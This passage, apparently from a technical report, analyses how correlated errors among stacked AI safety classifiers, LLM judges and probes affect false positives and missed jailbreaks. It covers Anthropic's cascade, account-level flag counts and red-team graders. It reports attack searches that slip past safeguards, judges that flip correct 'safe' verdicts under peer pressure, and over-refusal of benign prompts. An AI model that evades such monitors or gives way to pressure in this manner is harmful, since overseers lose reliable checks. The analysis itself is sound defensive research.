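The counts also show why it worked. The two detectors that raised false alarms flagged 38 and 22 photographs, with four in common, compared with an expected 4.2 if they were independent. Ali also ran three of the detectors on a larger set of 2,000 synthetic images and 2,000 photographs, where the same two flagged 336 and 110 photographs. They had 32 or 33 in common, compared with about 18 under independence, which gives a φ of about 0.08. Ali's published correlations cover only the synthetic images, so they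 describe shared detections and misses.

A φ of 0.08 did little harm here because the detectors' false positive rates were already high. Their joint false positive rate would have been 0.9% if they were independent, and the correlation raised it to about 1.6%. In the running example, the same φ would leave about 81 benign requests with two flags and a PPV of 9%. So even this pair, for which corroboration worked, would be too strongly correlated if harmful requests were as rare as in that example, unless φ fell at a stricter cut-off.

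The low correlation is a little surprising because both detectors build on the image model SigLIP2. But one also uses a second base model, and the detectors' developers list different training sets. We can't tell from a single pair of detectors which of these differences mattered.

Recall fell more in the larger test, where requiring two of the three detectors to agree cut the false positive rate from 20.7% to 1.7% but reduced recall from 95.7% to 69.5%. In the smaller test, a commercial detector from Hive caught 84% of the synthetic images by itself and flagged none of the 200 photographs, although its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. Ali leaves open whether one detector with a stricter cut-off would do as well as two that must agree.

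Half of the test images were synthetic, which also inflates the precision. If only one image in a thousand were synthetic, requiring two of the five detectors to agree would raise the PPV twelvefold, from about 0.35% to 4.4%, but more than nine in ten flags would still be false.

### False positives in larger stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model with weak safety training. Two safeguards filtered the prompt's text. A guard model checked both prompts and answers, and two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the chat model's activations at a middle and an early layer. The last two were a system prompt that encouraged refusal and a method that answered several altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote.

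The researchers ran each safeguard separately on 100 benign prompts, which were harmless counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the chat model refused. For 60% of the prompts, at least one safeguard's run ended in a false refusal. Independent refusals would have given 81%, and complete overlap would have given 39%, the rate of the strictest safeguard. The false refusals were therefore positively correlated across safeguards.

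Much of this overlap comes from the model itself. Vicuna refused eight of the 100 prompts with no safeguard, and each safeguard's total includes the model's own refusals. If all seven totals include those eight prompts and the remaining refusals are independent, at least one safeguard would refuse 68% of the prompts, so the model's own refusals would account for 13 of the 21 percentage points between 81% and 60%. The table makes the same comparison for 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals.

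| Assumption or measurement | 100 matched prompts refused | 400 OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 39% | 86% |
| Measured separately, refused by at least one | 60% | 90% |
| Independent apart from the model's own refusals | 68% | 92% |
| Fully independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

On OR-Bench, the model's own refusals explain most of the apparent correlation.

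One safeguard, the middle-layer probe, did overlap strongly with the model's own refusals. It blocked 26 of the 100 matched prompts, and the total number refused with the probe in place was also 26, so it must have blocked all eight prompts that Vicuna would have refused anyway. If the two were independent, the expected overlap would be about two prompts; the φ between them is 0.50. The early-layer probe blocked seven prompts, none of them among those eight. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a refusal from the model would only weakly confirm a flag from the middle-layer probe, at least on prompts that resemble harmful ones.

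A probe's false positive rate also depends heavily on the benign requests used to measure it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's cut-off to block 1% of a general set of instructions. At that cut-off, it blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts and 15% of the benign prompts from OR-Bench.

The assembled stack refused every prompt that at least one safeguard had refused on its own, plus 23 that none had. The refusal-encouraging system prompt and the altered copies change the chat model's input, so later safeguards receive different text or activations than they did when run alone. The formula for joint false positives applies only when both classifiers classify the same input, so it could not have predicted those 23 refusals.

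This experiment measured an any-flag rule, because one refusal was enough. It shows that the safeguards' false positives overlap, but not how many benign prompts several safeguards would all flag, which determines PPV after several flags.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* comes closer, because its panel flagged an item only if at least four of six language models called it unsafe. The models came from five families, and the researchers tested them on six datasets. Individually, the models wrongly flagged 36.4% of benign items on average. The panel wrongly flagged 21.6%, about two and a half times the 8.6% expected from independent errors at the same individual rates.

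In another condition of the same study, the models answered again after seeing a message in which six simulated peers declined to give an opinion. The average false positive rate rose to 56.5%, and the panel's rate was 43.0%, almost exactly the 43.9% that independence predicts. This match isn't strong evidence of independence, because a benign item gets 3.4 flags on average, which puts the threshold of four close to the middle of the distribution. Correlation produces more items with very many or very few flags, but it doesn't much change the share that get at least four. It has a much larger effect on a rule that requires every model to flag an item, because that rule depends on the extreme end of the distribution.

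When the six simulated peers wrongly labelled benign items unsafe, the average false positive rate reached 87.5%, and the panel flagged every benign item in all six datasets. In a test on four of the models, even one such peer made them about 12 percentage points more likely to abandon a correct "safe" verdict. The models switched to "unsafe" after 75% of the messages that contradicted a "safe" verdict, but switched to "safe" after only 17% of those that contradicted an "unsafe" one.

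If an operator tells a second language model that the first one raised a flag, the second may therefore agree because of what it was told, and the operator may mistake that agreement for confirmation. Hiding the first verdict from the second model avoids this problem. The simulated peers were only lines of text in a prompt, so a score from a real classifier might have a different effect.

Gorbett and colleagues directly measured something close to the error rate among double positives. Their models judged factual claims, so a false positive was a false claim accepted as true. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Reading the models' internal activations instead of their written answers cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% on average. The improvement came entirely from better accuracy, since the correlation between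 errors was slightly higher for activations (0.28) than for written answers (0.25).

The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so an operator needs a figure for the two classifiers it plans to use, not just the average.

### Shared misses

Studies of shared misses measure how much harm gets past a stack in which any safeguard can block a request, but they don't give φ for false positives.

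In Yang's main results, two of the judges, Haiku and Opus, each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, but it and Opus both missed only 1.3% (seven actions), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. With *g* for the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates,

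multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln *g*.

For Haiku and Opus this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.3. Two independent layers would score 2, and two layers that had equal miss rates and always missed the same actions would score 1. When Yang counted a request for human review as a miss, every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rule layer paired with any judge scored between 1.9 and 2.1.

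Yang reports no advantage from mixing judges from different vendors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher with the Claude judges than they did with each other, but its verdicts came from an older run with no record of the exact version or settings. It also asked for human review much more often than the others, and the gap halved when Yang stopped counting those requests as catches. The DeepSeek judge, for which Yang logged the model version on every call, scored 1.26 to 1.34 with the other judges.

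Adding a different kind of safeguard seems to have helped more than adding a judge from a different vendor. When Yang added a fourth layer to stacks of three judges, text rules caught far more of the remaining dangerous actions than another judge did, if requests for human review counted as misses. A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to this benefit. Extra cloud-computing rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that the three judges had missed.

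Yang did not establish that the rule layer is independent of the judges. Before collecting the new verdicts, he set a standard for independence: a miss by the rule layer could at most double or halve the odds of a miss by the judge. None of the four pairs met it. For one pair, the 90% confidence interval was wide, from a third of the odds to ten times the odds, because the two had only two misses in common. On 558 risky pieces of code from another team's benchmark, where every layer missed most cases, the rule layer's pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

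The rule layer also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of 87 that its rules were not written for. Independent errors are of limited use when there are that many. Nobody tried to evade the gates in Yang's experiment, but an attacker who knew the rules could word an action so that none of them matched.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks. For 100 harmful requests, they ran a separate automated search against each safeguard for wordings that would get past it and draw out a harmful answer. Because the searches were separate, φ measures whether the same kinds of request got through, but doesn't show whether any one prompt would have got past both safeguards.

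Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected chat model had an average φ of 0.62, so the search could produce a correlation of this size without any safeguards. No pair was measurably above that level, so these correlations don't establish shared weaknesses.

Much of the correlation came from differences between the requests. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ among these 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The six pairs with the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. But the guard let through only 3% of the attacks, so there were few successes from which to measure a correlation. A second attack method got through the guard 19% of the time.

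Giving two safeguards the same prompts can also produce a misleading φ. The early-layer probe and one of the text filters each blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so the chat model's own answers decided every outcome for both, and their φ was 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts to detect such cases.

Measuring the safeguards separately gave overly optimistic results for attacks, as it had for refusals. Without the guard model, 47% of the requests got past all six remaining safeguards when the search attacked them one at a time, compared with 57% when it attacked them as a single system.

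### Why two effective votes are not two flags

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures error correlation in a panel of nine language models from seven companies. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The study pools every kind of error, so its correlations don't separate false positives from misses.

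The average φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. The study converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics. For *k* judges with an average φ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine judges therefore provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. This means that the average of nine equally correlated votes varies as much as the average of 2.18 independent votes would. Adding more judges barely helps, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

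The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Majority voting over all 1,000 items was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.456.

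Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the calculation with 32 judges on three sets of similar language questions and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also asked a different group of 32 models whether 1,000 online comments were toxic, a task much closer to misuse classification. That panel had 1.68 effective votes, which implies an average φ of about 0.58. Toxic comments are far more common than serious misuse, and this φ combines false positives with misses.

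The number of effective votes depends on what a researcher wants the panel to do. Li and colleagues also compared the spread of the judges' answers on the three language tasks with the spread of people's answers. The panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely it reproduced the human answers, and to 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by how varied its deviations from those answers were.

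None of these numbers can replace the number of flags in the PPV formula. Suppose the two classifiers in the running example have a φ of 0.391 among benign requests. They then provide 1.44 effective votes, and raising the likelihood ratio of 900 to the power 1.44 would give a PPV of about 15%. The true PPV is 2.0%, because about 392 of the first classifier's 1,000 false positives also get the second flag. The effective-votes formula describes an average of votes, whereas PPV after two flags depends on how often both classifiers are wrong about the same benign request.

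Yang's measure suits this purpose better when applied to false positives instead of misses. In the same example, the joint false positive rate is 0.0392%, and ln 0.000392 / ln 0.001 gives 1.14 layers. The result depends on the error rates as well as φ. Haiku and Opus have a slightly higher φ of 0.43 among their misses, but the pair counts as more layers, 1.3, because each model misses about one dangerous action in ten.

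### Why estimates of difficulty differ

Estimates of the share explained by difficulty range from 6.8% in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to 71% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment. Each study measured difficulty differently and used it to explain a different quantity, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

Alotaibi and Ahmed rated a harmful request as easy if their attack often succeeded with it against the unprotected model. Most of their safeguards barely changed the outcome of an attack, so this rating nearly duplicated the results it was supposed to explain. It is therefore unsurprising that difficulty explained a high share of the correlation, 71%. The share fell to 34% for Llama-2, a chat model that refuses much more readily, and to 48% with the second attack method. Even on the original data, the share was 83% when a statistical model was used to predict the correlation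 that difficulty alone would produce, rather than measuring what remained after controlling for difficulty.

Yang rated an action's difficulty by how many of the other gates got it wrong. When only the two remaining judges were counted, difficulty explained 53.9% or 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on whether a request for human review counted as a catch or a miss. Adding the rule layer cut these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. Whether the rules miss an action has little to do with how hard it is for a language model, so including them made the difficulty rating less accurate.

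*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it. When items are sorted into three groups, difficulty explains 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, rising to 13.5% with ten groups. But this measure misses difficulty peculiar to language models, since an item can be easy for people and hard for models. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. A rating based on other models' errors includes this difficulty, along with any mistakes the models share through their training.

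All three estimates concern misses or pooled errors, so none of them shows how much of the overlap in false positives comes from the difficulty of the cases. That share may differ from the estimates, because Yang's rule layer and DeepSeek judge overlapped little on dangerous actions, but both wrongly flagged harmless commands that resembled an attack.

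## Second-stage classifiers and repeated flags on one account

In deployed systems, a second flag usually arises when a stronger classifier examines what one that uses less compute has flagged, or when the same classifiers flag one user several times. In both cases, the second flag can look like the result of a new test while largely repeating the first.

### Anthropic's two-stage cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

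This version is a cascade. A probe on Claude's internal activations scores every exchange while Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a cut-off, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange too. The system then calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and flags the exchange for refusal if the result is high enough. During a month-long trial on live traffic that began on 1 December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. About one escalated exchange in 110 therefore ended in a flag.

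The table compares this system with three earlier designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together.

| Design | Traffic escalated | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | – | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | – | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | about 10% | 0.036% | 27.8 |
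| Probe, then probe plus classifier | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In its announcement, Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured that older figure as the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, which is only about 19 extra refusals, and their system looked only for chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for the wider set of weapons, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that.

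### What the two stages share

The second stage depends on the first, because the probe's score carries more than half the weight in the final score. The scores are logits (the logarithm of the odds of harm), so a score of zero means a 50% probability. Suppose the system refuses at a final score of 3 (Anthropic has not published the real cut-off). If the probe's score is 2, the system refuses only if the classifier's score is at least 4.2, which corresponds to a 98.6% probability of harm. If the probe's score is 6, the system refuses even when the classifier's score corresponds to a probability of only 34%, so it can flag an exchange that the second classifier alone would rate as probably harmless.

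This is a reasonable way to combine evidence, since scores carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts and Bayes' rule also adds log odds. But the final flag already includes the probe's score, so counting that flag as a second positive counts the probe twice.

The two stages may also share training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained an experimental probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about a quarter of the examples they had used for the external classifiers. They replaced the original yes-or-no labels with graded scores from another Constitutional Classifier, fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, though the original labels worked about as well. The deployed probe on Sonnet 4.5 may have been trained differently. If it wasn't, a benign topic missing from the constitution could mislead both stages.

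There is also evidence that the stages complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe, the Haiku classifier and a smaller external classifier on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract weapons information. The Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the external classifier's. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores also let through fewer attacks than using either alone, when each method was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

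This result concerns missed attacks. Two safeguards can miss different attacks yet flag the same benign requests, as two of Yang's gates for AI agents did. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but don't report how many of those requests the classifiers also flagged.

### How much the first stage adds

The earlier cascade of two external classifiers allows a rough estimate of the overlap on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set its second-stage classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. The single exchange classifier, set the same way, refused 0.038% of production traffic, and the whole cascade refused 0.036%. If the second-stage classifier would also have refused 0.038% by itself, the first stage must have escalated about 95% of what the second would have flagged. If their verdicts had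 been independent, the first stage would have escalated only 10% of that traffic, and the cascade would have refused about 0.004% of all traffic.

The comparison is rough because the exchange classifier and the second-stage classifier came from different base models and ran in different weeks. The implied correlation (φ) of 0.055 is close to 0.058, the maximum possible when one classifier flags 10% of traffic and the other flags 0.038%, so its small size doesn't mean the classifiers are nearly independent.

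The first stage of a cascade needs to escalate most of the exchanges that the second stage would flag, because otherwise it would probably miss some real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's cut-off low enough to escalate the vast majority of their red-team examples. As a result, a flag from the whole cascade raises the odds of harm about as much as a flag from the second-stage classifier running alone. An operator who multiplied the two stages' likelihood ratios would overstate those odds almost tenfold.

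Some first-stage classifiers only recognise topics. For example, Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which describes a fast first-tier classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Suppose 1% of the million requests in the running example are about biology, including all ten harmful ones. The topic filter sends 10,000 requests to the second stage, and the probability that a request is harmful rises from 1 in 100,000 among all requests to 1 in 1,000 among those sent on.

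Suppose the second classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% across all traffic. If that rate also held for biology questions, the classifier would wrongly flag only ten of them, and the PPV would be 47%. But a classifier for biological weapons probably raises nearly all its false alarms on biology questions. It would then still wrongly flag 1,000 requests, or 10% of the biology questions, and the PPV would be 0.9%, the same as without the filter.

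### What a 0.05% flag rate says about PPV

A flag rate is the share of all queries that a system flags, harmful or not. It gives the PPV only in combination with sensitivity and prevalence:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / flag rate.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of traffic that is both harmful and flagged, divided by the share that is flagged. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 and a flag rate of 0.05%, the PPV is 0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.0005, or 1.8%. In a million queries, the system would flag 500, of which nine would be harmful. Perfect sensitivity at the same flag rate would raise the PPV only to 2%.

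In this example, if the probe escalates all ten harmful queries along with 54,990 benign ones, the PPV after the first stage is 0.018%. The second stage still raises the odds of harm about a hundredfold.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how common harmful queries can be. The system flags no more than 0.05% of traffic, so if it catches 90% of harmful queries, at most about 1 query in 1,800 is harmful. At the same sensitivity, if half the flags were correct, about 1 query in 3,600 would be harmful. Both figures depend heavily on sensitivity, which nobody has measured against real attackers. If the system caught only 10% of harmful queries, as many as 1 in 200 queries could be harmful.

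Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of queries refused. The difference is negligible if 98% of the flags are false. But treating every flag as false assumes a PPV of zero, when the PPV is the quantity to be estimated.

A lower flag rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher PPV either. If raising the cut-off halves both the flag rate and the sensitivity, the PPV stays the same.

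### Why developers still use cascades

The main benefit is lower compute use. In the earlier cascade, the first stage was a language model that read all traffic, and it used about 77% of the compute. A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reads activations Claude has already calculated. Removing that 77% and cutting escalations from 10% to 5.5% of traffic leaves about an eighth of the original compute, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

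A cascade can also be more accurate than one classifier. On the red-team exchanges, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone at the same refusal rate on WildChat. An operator could raise the cut-off and keep the same sensitivity, which should reduce false positives. The gain comes from the probe's extra information. An operator can measure the combined system's error rate directly, without assuming that the stages are independent.

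In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) found similar savings with a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade accepts a request if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. A language model decides only the cases in between, about 8% of the total in one version. One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

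Each flag from this cascade comes from either the probe or the language model alone, not from agreement between them. To check for agreement, an operator would have to run both on the same requests. The published error rates suggest that their false positives would overlap mainly on benign security questions that resemble attacks, where the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.1%. On ordinary coding prompts, the rates were 0.7% and 0.3%.

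Suppose security questions make up 1% of benign traffic, and the two classifiers err independently within that group and within the rest of the benign traffic. Both would then flag about 115 benign requests in a million, most of them security questions, whereas multiplying the classifiers' overall false positive rates predicts 33. With ten harmful requests and a sensitivity of 0.9 for each classifier, the PPV after two flags would be 7%, rather than the 20% implied by the lower count.

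Developers sometimes choose to accept errors of this kind. When Kramár and colleagues set their cut-offs, they gave a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a security question that resembled an attack. This weighting is sensible if the aim is to disturb as few users as possible, but it concentrates the remaining false positives on people who work in security.

### Benign users who keep to one subject

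Users tend to return to the same subjects, so a benign user who gets one false flag is more likely than others to get another. The rate of false flags can vary widely with the subject. Sharma and colleagues' first-generation classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% of queries beyond those that Claude itself had refused.

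These results are from January 2025, and newer classifiers may do better, but they still illustrate the effect of a rule that sends an account to human review after three flags. The table gives the probability that a benign user who asks ten questions gets at least three flags, assuming the verdicts are independent given the subject.

| Benign questions | False positive rate | Chance of three or more flags in ten |
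|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in the running example | 0.1% | 1 in 8.4 million |
| General chemistry (MMLU) | 1.5% | 1 in 2,700 |
| Chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4% | 1 in 250 |
| Graduate-level chemistry (GPQA) | 26% | 1 in 2 |

Suppose a million people each ask ten questions. Ten of them are misusers who ask only harmful questions, and the classifier flags 90% of those questions. The classifier's false positive rate is 26% for 1,000 chemists and 0.1% for everyone else. All ten misusers will almost certainly get at least three flags, but so will about 506 chemists, so the PPV of at least three flags is 1.9%.

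An operator who knew only the average false positive rate, 0.126%, would expect fewer than one benign account to reach three flags and would calculate a PPV of 98%. The error in these estimates comes entirely from 0.1% of benign users.

Reducing the classifier's false positives on that subject would greatly raise the PPV, because the chance of three false flags falls roughly with the cube of the false positive rate when that rate is low. If the chemists' rate were 2.6% instead of 26%, only about two of them would reach three flags, and the PPV would be 84%. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on these chemistry questions at a fixed level of robustness.

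Even these calculations overstate the classifier's predictive value. A chemist who asks ten questions about one toxic compound may get the same false positive ten times, and so may a user who keeps rephrasing a question after a refusal. In both cases, the later flags add little or no evidence of misuse.

### Heavy users and fixed flag counts

A user can also collect false flags by sending many requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 benign requests has an 8% chance of at least three flags, even if every verdict is independent. For a company whose software sends 10,000 requests, the chance is 99.7%.

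*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* describes a surveillance system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. If the chance of each match doubled to 1%, as it might for people who attract more scrutiny, about 83,000 innocent people in a million would reach 15 matches, roughly 370 times as many.

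Operators could use the share of a user's requests that get flagged instead of the number of flags, but the share is unreliable for users who have sent few requests. One false flag in ten requests gives a flag rate of 10%, which looks alarming.

Anthropic researchers have used both kinds of rule to decide which participants in their bounty programmes were really red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three classifier blocks. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users with a refusal rate above 5%.

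The three-block rule would have been useless for identifying attackers among the general public. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. If that rate applied independently to each query, an ordinary user who sent 15 queries would have a 99% chance of at least three blocks. The rule was reasonable for the bounty programme because Anthropic had invited the participants to attack the system, so the prevalence of attackers was high.

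### Persistent misuse also repeats

Repeated flags are still useful, because someone trying to build a weapon or break into a network will probably need more than one answer. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects attackers seeking biological or chemical help to probe persistently and to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. It also warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful workflow.

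A weak classifier can still catch a persistent user because it has many chances to flag them. If the classifier catches 40% of harmful requests and its verdicts are independent, a user who sends ten harmful requests has an 83% chance of being flagged at least three times. But misses can be correlated too, so a user with a reliable jailbreak may send all ten without being flagged.

Prevalence among accounts also differs from prevalence among requests, as with OpenAI's per-user and per-message figures on distress. Suppose the million requests in the running example come from 100,000 users who send ten each. If ten different users send the ten harmful requests, then 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, which is ten times the prevalence among requests. But each misuser sends only one harmful request, so a three-flag rule would miss nearly all of them. If one user sends all ten, only 1 account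 in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, but the rule will almost certainly catch it.

How strongly repeated flags indicate misuse depends on which benign users the reviewer compares the account with. At a sensitivity of 0.9, a persistent misuser will almost certainly get three or more flags in ten requests. Getting three or more flags multiplies the odds of misuse by about 8.4 million if the alternative is an ordinary user with a 0.1% false positive rate, but only doubles them if the alternative is a chemist with a 26% rate.

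The exact number of flags can help separate these cases. Nine flags in ten requests would favour the misuser over the chemist by more than 9,000 to 1, if the verdicts were independent. Exactly three would favour the chemist, because a misuser who sent only harmful requests would normally get about nine. A misuser who mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones could also get exactly three, so a reviewer would also need to read the conversations.

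### When an early flag changes later verdicts

Some systems treat a user differently after a flag. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A separate safeguard, called safety context, combines safety signals from a user's different conversations.

Both can be good ways to prevent harm, because a message that looks innocent alone may look dangerous after the previous ten. But a later refusal then depends partly on the earlier flag. Suppose a false flag makes the system strict enough to refuse 5% of a user's benign requests instead of 0.1%. The user then has a 40% chance of at least one more refusal in the next ten requests, compared with 1% before. An operator who treated that refusal as new evidence would be counting the original mistake again. Hiding the user's history from the classifier would avoid this,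 but would also remove useful context.

A human reviewer can add more information than another automated flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained reviewers who assess flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. The conversation may show, for example, that a suspicious question came from someone writing a chemistry assignment. Reviewers can dismiss a case, escalate it or find grounds for a ban.

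### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the best-documented case of account enforcement, OpenAI banned a user who later committed a mass killing. DW reported that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's earlier decisions about the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After OpenAI's automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

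The automated flag and the human review led to a ban but not to a police referral. The letter doesn't give the number of flags on the account, so the case can't show whether repeated flags would have been stronger evidence than one. OpenAI had set a higher standard for referring an account to the police than for closing it, which makes sense because a mistaken referral can do more harm to an innocent user. By the time of the letter, it had made its referral criteria more flexible to allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

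The reasons for the original decision are disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to warn police after flagging the conversations (*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, Tech Times, 2026). If the recommendations were overruled, better classifiers would not have changed the outcome, because staff had already recognised the danger.

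One case can't establish the PPV of such a flag, however terrible the outcome. That would require knowing how many accounts OpenAI banned on similar evidence and how many of their users went on to plan or commit violence. If 1,000 accounts had looked equally worrying and one user had attacked people, referring all 1,000 to the police would have had a PPV of 0.1%. Society might still want the referrals, since people can die when an attack is missed, but the police would need to know that nearly all of them were false alarms.

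The case also showed a weakness of counting flags by account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after the police had named her. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had not caught her. When a banned user opens a new account that the operator can't link to the old one, the count of flags starts again from zero. Linking accounts more aggressively would reduce such misses, but it could also combine the flags of different people who share a computer or an internet connection.

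## Repeated red-team probes scored by the same grader

Developers also repeat tests on purpose when they red-team a model. A red-team probe is a prompt that a tester sends to see whether the model will give a harmful answer. It is unrelated to the activation probes in some safeguards. A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether the answer is harmful. A harmful answer is called a breach.

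The grader works like a screening test for answers instead of requests. Prevalence is the share of answers that are truly harmful, and a recorded breach is a positive result. As a model becomes safer, true breaches become rarer, so false positives make up a growing share of recorded breaches.

Grader errors can make most recorded breaches false. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses an ensemble of graders that misses 16.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. This ensemble had the best balance of those tested, and its designers preferred false alarms to misses. If 10 of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would record about 8 true breaches and 375 false ones, a PPV of 2.2%. Most recorded breaches would be true only if more than 31% of answers were harmful.

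Even a much better grader will record a false breach if testers make enough attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false breach in *K* attempts as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*, where *f* is the grader's false positive rate and errors are independent. At a false positive rate of 1%, a model that never gives a harmful answer has a 63% chance of a recorded breach in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 400. Testers use an any-flag rule when they count a request as breached if any attempt is graded a success.

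Grader errors can also make the safer of two systems look worse. Suppose 10% of one system's answers are harmful and 5% of another's, and the grader catches 84% of harmful answers from both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first system's safe answers but 20% of the second's, it will record breach rates of 13% for the first and 23% for the second, even though the second is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about relative safety rest on comparisons that are invalid for reasons like this.

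### Three kinds of repetition

A tester who doubts a recorded breach can repeat the grading, the answer or the prompt. Each kind of repetition leaves a different source of error in place.

| Repeated step | What stays the same | What a second positive supports | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same answer again | Prompt, answer, grader | The first label was not a random slip | The grader consistently misjudges this answer |
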